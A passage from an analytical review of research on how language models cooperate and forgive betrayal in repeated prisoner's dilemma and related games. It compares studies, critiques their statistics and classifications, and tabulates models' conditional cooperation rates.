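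| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4* | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5* | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6* | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Thinking) | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
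| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.3* | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1* | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |

Only five models had forgiveness rates above 10%, and none reached 25%. Four of those five had overall cooperation rates below 40%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest cooperation rate of any non-Anthropic model but the lowest forgiveness rate in the study.

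The models at the top of the table made a much larger share of their cooperative moves after a defection than Opus did. By the same calculation as before, the share was about 14% for GPT-4o Mini, 27% for DeepSeek R1, 31% for Ministral and 63% for Llama.

It's less clear that these models were forgiving. Ministral cooperated only 48% of the time after the opponent cooperated. A model that often fails to return cooperation may also often fail to return defection, because its choices depend only weakly on the opponent's. GPT-4o Mini is a better candidate for forgiveness, because it returned cooperation about two thirds of the time and still cooperated after 18% of defections, compared with 10% for generous tit-for-tat.

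### Labels for the models

Affonso sorts the models into types by their two conditional rates. His main text has four types, but the supplement defines six.

| Label | After cooperation | After defection | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Above 60% | Below 10% | 10 |
| Grudge-holder | Above 60% | Below 3% | 3 |
| Moderate reciprocator | At least 40%, but not strict | Lower than after cooperation | 6 |
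| Weak reciprocator | 20% to 40% | Lower than after cooperation | 2 |
| Unconditional defector | Below 20% | Below 10% | 3 |
| Anti-reciprocator | Any | Higher than after cooperation | 1 |

In Affonso's table, all six Claude models are strict reciprocators, which he likens to tit-for-tat. The grudge-holders, which he likens to grim trigger, are the three Gemini 3 models, counting Gemini 3.1 Pro.

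A forgiveness rate can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grudge-holding, so a perfect tit-for-tat player would meet the definition of a grudge-holder. Unlike a grudge-holder, a tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation once the opponent does.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely cooperated right after a defection, but that doesn't mean they stopped cooperating for good. In Affonso's round-by-round figures, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 34 of its 61 matches in round 3 and in 40 of them in round 5. So in at least six matches it defected and later resumed cooperating, which a grim-trigger player never does. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cooperated in more matches in round 5 (23) than in round 4 (21).

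The frontier data are also too sparse to support a 3% threshold. Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. The 95% Wilson intervals are 2.3% to 8.6% and 1.2% to 6.3%, and both should be wider because rounds in the same match are not independent. The evidence of a difference is much stronger for two cheaper models. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after about 6 of 1,875 defections and Claude Haiku 4.5 after about 121 of 2,370. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, though the two models may not have faced the same opponents.

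Affonso doesn't apply the threshold consistently either. GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, which makes it a grudge-holder by his definition, but he labels it a strict reciprocator. He then says that group's forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% "prevent permanent lock-in to mutual defection", although GPT-4.1's rate is well below that range. Even at 4.5% a round, a player caught in mutual defection for the last five rounds of a match has only about a 21% chance of forgiving at least once, so most such matches would stay locked until the end.

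### Llama's reversed pattern

LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2%) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%). The difference is probably real, because it comes from over 3,000 rounds and would still be about two and a half standard errors if dependence between rounds in the same match made the variance five times as large as it would be for independent rounds.

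Affonso writes that Llama's pattern matches no equilibrium strategy or heuristic in the game theory literature, but one of his own scripts, win-stay-lose-shift, comes close if it opens with a defection. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it earns 5 by defecting and so never switches to cooperation. Against one that always defects, it earns 1, switches to cooperation, earns 0, switches back, and repeats the cycle. Over ten rounds, it cooperates after none of the cooperator's moves and after five of the defector's first nine, which is Llama's pattern in an extreme form. The published rates imply that Llama did usually open with a defection, cooperating in only about a quarter of first rounds.

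Llama didn't follow this rule closely. The rule would produce very different cooperation rates against different opponents, but Llama's rate hardly varied. Its standard deviation across matches was 9.9 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for Opus 4.6 and about 12.6 for a player that cooperated at random in 20% of rounds. So Llama cooperated at a low and fairly steady rate whoever it played, though slightly more often with defectors.

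Affonso also warns that opponents could exploit Llama by defecting to elicit cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and if the pooled rate held, an opponent that always defected would average about 1.9 points a round against Llama. That is more than the 1 point it would get against a constant defector, but well below the 3 points from mutual cooperation. The same opponent would do slightly better against Ministral, at about 2.0 points, even though Ministral cooperates more after cooperation than after defection. A high forgiveness rate makes a model exploitable here, regardless of how it responds to cooperation.

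*The Memory Curse* (2026), by contrast, names Llama-3.3-70B as one of the clearest examples of consistent cooperation. It attributes this to a strong prior toward cooperative play and explicit reasoning about the benefits of cooperation in repeated interaction. When the consistently cooperative models met early defections, they often used cooperative moves as signals to preserve or repair trust. A stable trait of Llama seems unlikely to explain both results. The prompt or the game probably accounts for much of the difference. If so, Llama's place in Affonso's ranking may not carry over to other settings.

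### Did the models face the same test?

Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round before 72% of its moves, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus had faced Haiku's mix of moves but kept its own rates of cooperating after an opponent cooperated or defected, it would have cooperated in about 54% of rounds, and its lead over Haiku would have shrunk from 32 percentage points to 14.

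Haiku caused some of that difference in opponents by defecting, since scripts like tit-for-tat defect in response. Some also comes from the study design, because Haiku played against other models too, including GPT-5 Nano, which defected almost every time. The published data don't separate these two causes, but comparing only matches against the same scripts would.

The sixteen mostly cheaper models don't seem to have faced the same opponents either. Their trial counts range from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. When the models are ranked by trial count, the count drops by an average of 200 from one model to the next. One pairing of models takes 190 trials (38 games, played five times each), so Affonso most likely credits each match between two models to only one of them. Match counts in the cooperation games, which the reciprocity table uses, show a similar decline,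 from 616 to 262. If matches are credited this way, Gemini 2.0 Flash's conditional rates include matches against nearly all the other models, while Qwen 3.5 Flash's come almost entirely from matches against scripted opponents and copies of itself.

The frontier data also has gaps. With one trial of each combination, all nine frontier models should have the same number of cooperation matches, but they have between 56 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 90 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3). If a model's missing matches were mostly against hostile scripts, its cooperation rate would be too high.

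Pooling ten games also makes it less clear what counts as a betrayal, and not only in the harshest prisoner's dilemma. In the medium version, the betrayer gets 6 points and the victim gets 0, and players who take turns betraying each other earn exactly as much as players who always cooperate. In the public goods game, each player contributes from 0 to 10 tokens, and someone has to decide which amounts count as defection. In the El Farol game, staying home when the bar is full is sensible for everyone.

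However, the reciprocity table may cover fewer games than Affonso lists. His methods section says El Farol runs for 20 rounds, so each match should yield 19 pairs of consecutive rounds. Yet for all 25 models, the number of pairs is exactly nine times the number of matches, as if every match had ten rounds. If the table consists mainly of prisoner's dilemmas, it is better evidence about betrayal than the paper's description suggests.

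### Providers, generations and size

Affonso calls a model's provider the dominant predictor of how much it cooperates. The simple averages of the models' rates are 60% for Anthropic's six models, 35% for Google's six and 30% for OpenAI's eight. His provider table gives slightly lower figures of 55%, 32% and 28%. He reports no formal test of this claim, reasonably citing the small number of models per provider.

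By a rough calculation, grouping the 25 models by provider accounts for about 40% of the variance between their cooperation rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. This is partly because three of the seven providers have only one model each, and a group of one always fits perfectly. Anthropic's four large models stand out, with cooperation rates all between 69% and 72%. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so it's hard to predict how a model will play from knowing only that OpenAI made it. Affonso attributes Anthropic's consistency to its training but acknowledges that he can't identify the cause from his data.

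The provider matters even less for forgiveness. Anthropic's Claude models forgave between 3.7% and 8.8% of defections, a range that falls within both OpenAI's (1.0% to 18.3%) and Google's (0.3% to 11.1%).

His claims about how cooperation changed across model generations partly depend on which models he compares. He reports that cooperation at OpenAI fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations. The 1.5% figure is for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4, cooperated in 48.4% of rounds, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. At Google, he reports a rise from 8.3% to 56.8%, but the newest Google model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 35.7%.

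Comparing models of similar size gives firmer trends, and it also shows that cooperation and forgiveness can move in opposite directions.

| Product line | Cooperation rate | Forgiveness rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini: 4o, 4.1, 5 | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% | 18.3%, 5.6%, 2.8% |
| Google Flash: 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% | 6.1%, 11.1%, 0.3% |

OpenAI's Mini models became less cooperative and less forgiving with each generation. Google's Flash models became far more cooperative overall, but the latest, Gemini 3 Flash, almost never cooperated after a defection. A company that chose it for its cooperation rate would get an agent that cooperates readily with cooperators but is unforgiving toward defectors.

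From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell eightfold and defection roughly doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7% of rounds. Affonso illustrates the OpenAI decline with a company that upgrades its purchasing agent between these two models, but wrongly says the new one "defects 33 times more frequently". The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, which defected in 98.5% of rounds, also about double GPT-4o Mini's rate. The headline 48-fold gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is likewise a ratio of cooperation rates. Their defection rates are 28.5% and 98.5%, a ratio of about 3.5.

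Model size may explain some of the apparent difference between providers. *LLMs play prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal round robin of about 10,000 games between more than 100 models. Within a series, models with more parameters defected less. Affonso's figures for the GPT-4.1 family show the same pattern: Nano cooperated in 15.1% of rounds, Mini in 38.5% and the full model in 53.7%, although the full model played only against scripted opponents. The larger models cooperated more because they returned cooperation more reliably. Forgiveness did not rise with size, and was 5.9% for Nano, 5.6% for Mini and 1.5% for the full model.

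### Evidence from other designs

Affonso registered extra conditions with cover stories, different goals and personality prompts, but did not run them at scale, so we don't know how much the ranking would change if the prompts were worded differently. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) includes a design suited to testing this. It keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fixed, and varies the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the game's history, with 30 simulations per condition. Each model plays against four scripts and a copy of itself. The design measures only average payoff and the cooperation rate, so to test forgiveness it would also need to measure how often a model cooperates after its opponent defects.

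*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which tested several of the same models, supports the finding that they rarely forgive. Four models, including Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Without noise, neutral strategies cooperated with each other between 88% and 100% of the time. Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached almost 100%, so the gap between providers in Affonso's data nearly vanished for these two models.

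Matches between neutral and aggressive strategies are more informative about betrayal. Claude's neutral strategies cooperated 28.7% of the time and their aggressive opponents 28.6%. The rates were 63.0% and 62.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 2.4% and 2.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Strategies that often forgave would have cooperated noticeably more than the opponents exploiting them, so frequent one-sided forgiveness is unlikely. Tit-for-tat would produce near-equal rates like these, since it returns about as many cooperative moves as it receives, but the rates don't show conclusively that the strategies copied their opponents move by move.

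Newer models may also rank differently. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents could apologise and transfer points as compensation before continuing the game. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and mutual cooperation followed every time. In one trial under the same condition, Claude transferred two points, recommended that both players choose option A, which was the defecting move, and then defected, as did its opponent. Some agents cited trust and mutual benefit when recommending A, so they may have misread which option was cooperative. Affonso's random letter labels prevent a preference for one letter from biasing the averages, but they don't prevent this kind of mistake. A model that meant to forgive but picked the wrong letter would be counted in his table as having retaliated.

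## How do models respond to betrayal in other two-player experiments?

Researchers tested language models for forgiveness well before Affonso's study, and their early results conflict. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 never forgave a single defection. Fontana and colleagues (2024) described two other models as more forgiving than people. In tournaments published in 2025, the rate of cooperation after a betrayal ranged from 0% to 63%, depending on the model and its opponents.

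### GPT-4 and a single defection

Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, whatever its opponent did. They wanted to see whether a model would start cooperating again with a partner that had defected only once, and found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round.

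The models answered with a single token, F or J, and gave no reasons. The temperature setting was zero, which makes a model almost always give its most likely answer, so repeating the same match would have added little. Akata and colleagues' changes to the prompt are more informative.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4's play |
|---|---|
| Options listed in a different order | Never cooperated again |
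| Options relabelled with numbers or other letters | Never cooperated again |
| Payoffs given as points, dollars or coins | Never cooperated again |
| GPT-4 knows that the other player will defect once and otherwise cooperate | Defected in every round |
| GPT-4 knows that the other player can sometimes make mistakes | Cooperated again from round 3 |

Most of GPT-4's defections in this experiment are weak evidence about forgiveness, because the program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against it in the last nine rounds earns 45 points, compared with 27 for cooperating. GPT-4 couldn't know in round 2 that the program would keep cooperating. By round 4 it had good evidence, because it had defected in round 2 and the program had still cooperated in round 3, when a tit-for-tat player would have retaliated. Only GPT-4's moves in rounds 2 and 3 clearly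 test how it responds to betrayal, because from round 4 on it may have been exploiting a partner that didn't retaliate.

Akata and colleagues recognised that constant defection can be the best reply here, so they added the sentence about mistakes to the prompt. People are more likely to forgive when they know that other players are fallible, and GPT-4 also became more forgiving. But it still defected in round 2, immediately after the betrayal, so its rate of cooperation at that point stayed at zero. It cooperated again in round 3, after the program had cooperated. Tit-for-tat would have made the same moves, and so would the shrewd selfish player described earlier, who retaliates once and then reconciles if the opponent has cooperated in the meantime.

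### Models against random defectors

Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against programs that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving and seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds.

The figure is easy to misquote. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, summarise the result by saying that earlier models were especially forgiving compared with humans, without mentioning the 30% condition or Llama 3. Fontana and colleagues also use 30% in a separate finding, that Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent that ever defected.

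The threshold is also approximate. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, then switched abruptly to cooperating somewhere between 60% and 70%. Fontana and colleagues put the change at a defection rate of 30% in one passage and 40% in another. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile opponents and never reached full cooperation, even with a program that always cooperated.

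Llama 3's cooperation rate jumped from under 30% to nearly 100% when the opponent never defected. Grim trigger would produce a similar jump. In a 100-round game against an opponent that defects one round in ten, a grim-trigger player cooperates for ten rounds on average and then defects for the rest. Its cooperation rate is therefore about 10%, compared with 100% against an opponent that never defects.

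A model that maximised its payoff would show none of these patterns, because defecting always earns more against a random opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability a, a player gains 5a + (1 − a) − 3a = 1 + a points a round by defecting, so the gain grows as the opponent becomes more cooperative. Yet Llama 2 defected against the more hostile opponents, where the gain was smaller, and began to cooperate where it was about 1.7 points a round. A model might do this because it mistakes the random opponent for a partner that will respond to its moves, or because it tends to treat opponents as they mostly treat it. The instructions don't explain the cooperation, because Fontana and colleagues told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run.

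The amount of history in the prompt also affected how Llama 2 played. Against a program that always defected, it switched to defection within about five to ten rounds. When the prompt contained the full history, however, it soon began cooperating again, and it cooperated all the time after round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favours positive-sounding options and has trouble using long prompts. Its cooperation in the later rounds could therefore be mistaken for forgiveness.

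In the main experiment, the prompt included only the last ten rounds, so it left out older betrayals. If an opponent has a 10% chance of defecting each round, the last ten rounds contain no defection about 35% of the time, so some apparent forgiveness could be a response to a history that shows no betrayal. This can't explain Llama 2's switch, because at a 30% defection rate such a history occurs only about 3% of the time.

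The comparison with people is weaker than the paper's title, *Nicer Than Humans*, implies. Fontana and colleagues took the human results from earlier experiments in which people mostly played always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Those people did not play against programs that defect at random, and they might have forgiven more or less if they had.

### The 2025 tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros measured cooperation after betrayal directly. They ran seven tournaments, each of them once:

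- Four compared older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with newer ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with a 10% or 25% chance that the match would end after each round.
- One raised that chance to 75% for the newer models.
- One went back to 10% but added a random player in every phase, which they call mutation.
- The last, the "showdown", put GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash up against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, again at 10%.

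Each of the first six tournaments began with two copies each of two language models and ten scripts, 24 players in total. In the first phase, every player played every other player, making 276 matches. The number of copies of each strategy was then multiplied by the square of its average score per move, relative to the mean across strategies, and rounded. This was repeated after each phase until the fifth.

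Six of the ten scripts appeared earlier: tit-for-tat, its generous and suspicious variants, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and random. The other four are more elaborate.

| Script | What it does |
|---|---|
| Alternator | Cooperates and defects in turn |
| Prober | Cooperates, defects and cooperates, then plays tit-for-tat if the opponent didn't retaliate, and otherwise defects for good |
| Gradual | Answers each defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice |
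| Bayesian | Estimates which of four simple strategies the opponent is using and plays the best reply |

Forgiving can improve a model's score against some of these scripts. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in round 1 and Prober defects in round 2, but a model that forgives either one can cooperate with it for the rest of the match. By the earlier calculation, this scores higher than defecting to the end when the stopping probability is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. Forgiving never improves the score against Alternator or random, which ignore what the other player does.

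The models had to work out whom they were facing from the moves alone. The prompt gave the rules, the stopping probability and the history of the current match, but nothing about the other players in the tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros report these rates for the newer models:

| Tournament | Model | Cooperation rate | After a betrayal | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 15.5% | 8.9% |
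| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| 25% | GPT-4o mini | 87.1% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.8% | 1.7% | 12.2% |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 16.7% | Never arose |
| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10%, mutation | GPT-4o mini | 87.3% | 23.4% | 11.6% |
| 10%, mutation | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| 10%, showdown | Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | 62.6% | 39.7% |
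| 10%, showdown | GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 47.3% | 16.3% |
| 10%, showdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 9.1% | 15.1% |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model, cooperating after 62.6% of betrayals, though it played in only one tournament. Its overall cooperation rate was almost identical to GPT-4o mini's, but it cooperated after betrayal more often, by 15 percentage points. GPT-4o mini forgave more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all five tournaments that both played.

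Payne and Alloui-Cros report that GPT-4o mini retaliated five times after being betrayed at 75%, which contradicts their description of its play there as a collapse into "pure, unconditional cooperation". They give its forgiveness rate as 16.7%, or one in six, so it evidently forgave once. Its cooperation rate was high because most of its moves came in the first round, before anyone could betray it. With only six cases, the 95% interval for its forgiveness rate is about 3% to 56%, so we can't tell from these data whether the short horizon made it more or less forgiving.

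They also argue that the models learned to forgive in the mutation tournament because the environment was noisy. But the models carried no memory from one match to the next and would not have known from the prompt that a random player kept returning, so they could only react to what happened within a match. The higher rates are more likely due to a different mix of opponents, or to chance.

The showdown results show how large this effect can be. GPT-4o mini forgave 47.3% of betrayals in the showdown and 15.5% in the ordinary 10% tournament. The model and the stopping probability were the same, and so was the prompt, as far as Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it. But the opponents were different. In the showdown, they were other language models, the Bayesian program and, in the early phases, a random player. These opponents cooperated most of the time, so a betrayal would often have followed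 a long run of cooperation. In the ordinary tournament, the opponents included Alternator, which betrays a cooperator every other round. A model that weighs the whole history would therefore forgive more in the showdown.

Some of the written rationales fit this explanation. In one match against random, Claude cooperated right after a betrayal, writing that this could lead to a longer cooperative relationship and a higher total score. That was a reasonable hope for a player that didn't know its opponent, though it can't work against random. In another match, an OpenAI model had cooperated in six of ten rounds against Prober, which had defected in eight and so had betrayed the model at least four times. The model then defected, citing Prober's record.

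At least one apparent act of forgiveness was a mistake. In round 5 of a match against the random strategy, one of OpenAI's models cooperated even though its opponent had just defected. Its stated reason was that both players had cooperated throughout. Payne and Alloui-Cros say that such errors were rare.

In the coded sample of rationales, models retaliated more often after a defection when they reasoned about the opponent's behaviour. OpenAI's older and newer models, taken together, retaliated 76.2% of the time with such reasoning and never in the roughly 23 cases without it. Google's models retaliated 96.6% of the time with such reasoning and 84.9% without it. The reasoning may have caused the retaliation, but a model that is about to retaliate may also be more likely to mention what its opponent did.

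### What forgiving cost

Claude lost little by forgiving. Each of the five strategies in the showdown began with four copies. Gemini and the Bayesian program ended with six each, Claude with five, GPT-4o mini with three, and Random with none.

Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute GPT-4o mini's decline to its friendliness, which opponents could exploit, but Claude was more forgiving and gained a copy. Differences of one or two copies in a single tournament are also weak evidence, since rounding alone can add or remove a copy.

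GPT-4o mini did much worse in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, where it had disappeared by the third phase. It lost points mainly by cooperating in first rounds against players that defected. Forgiveness can't have been the main reason, because the model forgave only about once. Tit-for-tat, which never cooperates right after a betrayal, died out in the same phase, as did generous tit-for-tat. By the end, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, and the other eight were suspicious tit-for-tat.

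Even then, GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17 points a move and Gemini 2.21. This small gap understates Gemini's advantage in the phases both models played. GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators to earn points from, while Gemini also played in the later phases, mostly against copies of itself that defected.

In the ordinary tournament at 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini, the less forgiving model, stayed at two. Their average scores were almost equal, at 2.80 and 2.79. In the mutation tournament, Gemini scored 2.83 and GPT-4o mini 2.75, and Gemini finished with three copies to GPT-4o mini's two. Neither model had a consistent advantage when matches were long.

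### When an opponent changes strategy

A betrayal can also be a lasting change in how the opponent plays. Singh and colleagues ran an Axelrod-style tournament of language models against 240 classical strategies, and a separate experiment in which the opponent switched strategy mid-match. They conclude that the models are nice, provocable and generous, and do as well as the best classical strategies.

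Their tournament results sit awkwardly with this description. The models steadily built up wins and a lead in points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players score the same in a round unless one betrays the other, so over a match

lead in points = 5 × (betrayals committed − betrayals suffered).

A player with a growing lead is therefore betraying its opponents more often than they betray it. Tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead, because it only defects after its opponent has. The appendix gives forgiveness scores for 13 classical strategies but none for a language model, so it's unclear how forgiving the models were.

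In the switching experiment, the models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and the ten human participants took 5.4. In line with this, Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that models rival or surpass people, but in their introduction they write that models adapted more slowly. They also claim that people cooperated more after the switch, but their table shows cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for models.

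The payoffs in that table raise further doubts. A model earns at most 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so a model that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37 points a round. The table gives 4.25 for such models. The figures could be in another unit, but the paper doesn't name one. It also doesn't name the models, and its checklist states that no human subjects took part.

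Singh and colleagues measure adaptation by counting the rounds a player takes to "recover" after the switch, which is also a poor guide to how quickly the player notices a betrayal. When the opponent went from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20% at once and then slowly rose again. If the opponent kept defecting, a player trying to maximise its points should have stopped cooperating for good. A fast recovery would then mean that the player quickly resumed cooperating with a defector. So this experiment doesn't establish whether models or people notice betrayal sooner.

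### Six models in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. In single-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all of them defected every time, but GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. Their benchmark, CoopEval, measures how far various arrangements restore cooperation. One is repeating the game with the same partner. Others change the game itself, for example by letting players sign contracts.

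The benchmark has four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest with another, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price. In the repeated version, the prompt stated an 80% chance of another round and showed the last three rounds. The models could answer with a probability of cooperating, and a program then used that probability to pick the move at random.

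The average payoff across all games and pairings was 0.07 without repetition and 0.59 with it, on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns by defecting and 1 is what everyone earns by cooperating. Results were best in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, so a cooperative partner could face betrayal from the start.

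CoopEval's payoffs gave the models less reason to forgive than the usual ones do. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a betrayal gives the betrayer 3 and the victim 0. By the earlier comparison, forgiving has a higher expected payoff than defecting to the end only if q, the probability that the betrayer is a tit-for-tat player who slipped, is above 1/(n − 1), where n is the expected number of rounds left. With an 80% chance of continuing, n is 5, so q must be above 1/4, compared with 1/7 for the usual payoffs.

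Tewolde and colleagues report that models defected 80% to 100% of the time against co-players that had defected in the previous round. This figure probably doesn't directly measure retaliation. It appears in a discussion of CoopEval's reputation condition, in which each player gets a new partner every round and sees the partner's record, so the co-player had usually defected against somebody else. A model that defects in response is punishing a stranger for a bad record, or protecting itself from that stranger, and hasn't necessarily been betrayed.

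The main text gives this range for the models as a group without tying it to particular games, so it shouldn't be quoted as a result for the prisoner's dilemma or for any one model. An appendix gives each model's cooperation rates, broken down by what the co-players did in the previous round.

According to the same discussion, the models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Much of their defection in this condition evidently had little to do with what the partner had done, which makes the 80% to 100% harder to interpret as retaliation. Average earnings were also much lower than with a fixed partner, at 0.32 when the prompt showed only the partner's own record and 0.23 when it also showed the records of the partner's earlier co-players.

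Cooperation with a fixed partner was more robust. In the prisoner's dilemma, it hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%, or the visible history between two and four rounds. In a simulation where better-scoring models became more common, average earnings across the four games rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Earnings could rise this way without the models becoming more forgiving, because fewer betrayals happen as cooperative pairs take over a population, leaving less to forgive.

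### Why the findings differ

| Study | Models | Kind of betrayal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4 | One defection in round 1 | Never cooperated again, or resumed in round 3 if told that players make mistakes |
| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 2, GPT-3.5 | Random defections | Close to always cooperate if the opponent defected in under 30% of rounds |
| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 3 | Random defections | Cooperated in under 30% of rounds |
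| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Claude 3 Haiku | Defections by models and two programs | Cooperated next 63% of the time |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-4o mini | Defections by scripts and models | Cooperated next 16% to 47% of the time |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Defections by scripts and models | Cooperated next 0% to 11% of the time |
| Singh and colleagues | Not named | Opponent switches to defection mid-match | Cooperation fell by about 20%, then slowly recovered |
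| Tewolde and colleagues | Six models as a group | Co-player defected last round, usually against someone else | Defected 80% to 100% of the time |

The opponents probably explain much of the disagreement. GPT-4o mini's forgiveness tripled between two of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments when little changed except the opponents, and a gap of that size between two studies could easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

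Forgiveness also varies with model generation, most clearly for Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a forgiveness rate of 5.1% in Affonso's data. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's data, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 39.7% of the time after mutual defection and 62.6% of the time after betrayal. Its forgiveness rate must lie between those two figures because it is a weighted average of them. Different opponents could explain some of the drop between generations but probably not all of it, since the two models in both studies had similar rates in each. Affonso's rates of 18.3% for GPT-4o mini and 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash both fall within the ranges that Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures allow.

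Newer models are not always less forgiving, though. GPT-4 forgave less than the newer GPT-4o mini, at least in the one situation that Akata and colleagues tested. Size may also matter, since GPT-4o mini is a small model.

Fontana and colleagues, Payne and Alloui-Cros, and Tewolde and colleagues all told their models to maximise their own points but got very different results, so the goal stated in the prompt doesn't explain the differences. GPT-4's response to the sentence about mistakes suggests that telling a model something about its opponent has more effect. None of the other experiments told the models that opponents could make mistakes, so a model that never forgave might have forgiven if it had known.

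Finally, the studies measure responses to betrayal differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros look at the next move after a betrayal, while Akata and colleagues look at the rest of the match. By Fontana and colleagues' definition, GPT-4 was forgiving when it knew that its partner could make mistakes, even though it retaliated at first.

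## Does cooperation stop when it no longer pays?

A selfish player forgives a betrayal only when it expects to score more by doing so. To test whether language models play this way, researchers have announced the last round, changed the payoffs, and changed how much the future counts. Most of these experiments measure cooperation in general, so they are better evidence on whether models play for points at all than on how they respond to betrayal.

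### The last round

A selfish optimiser that knows it has reached the last round should defect in every match, even against an opponent that has cooperated throughout. These are the cooperation rates that Affonso reports for nine of his 25 models, all of which knew when the game would end:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
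| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
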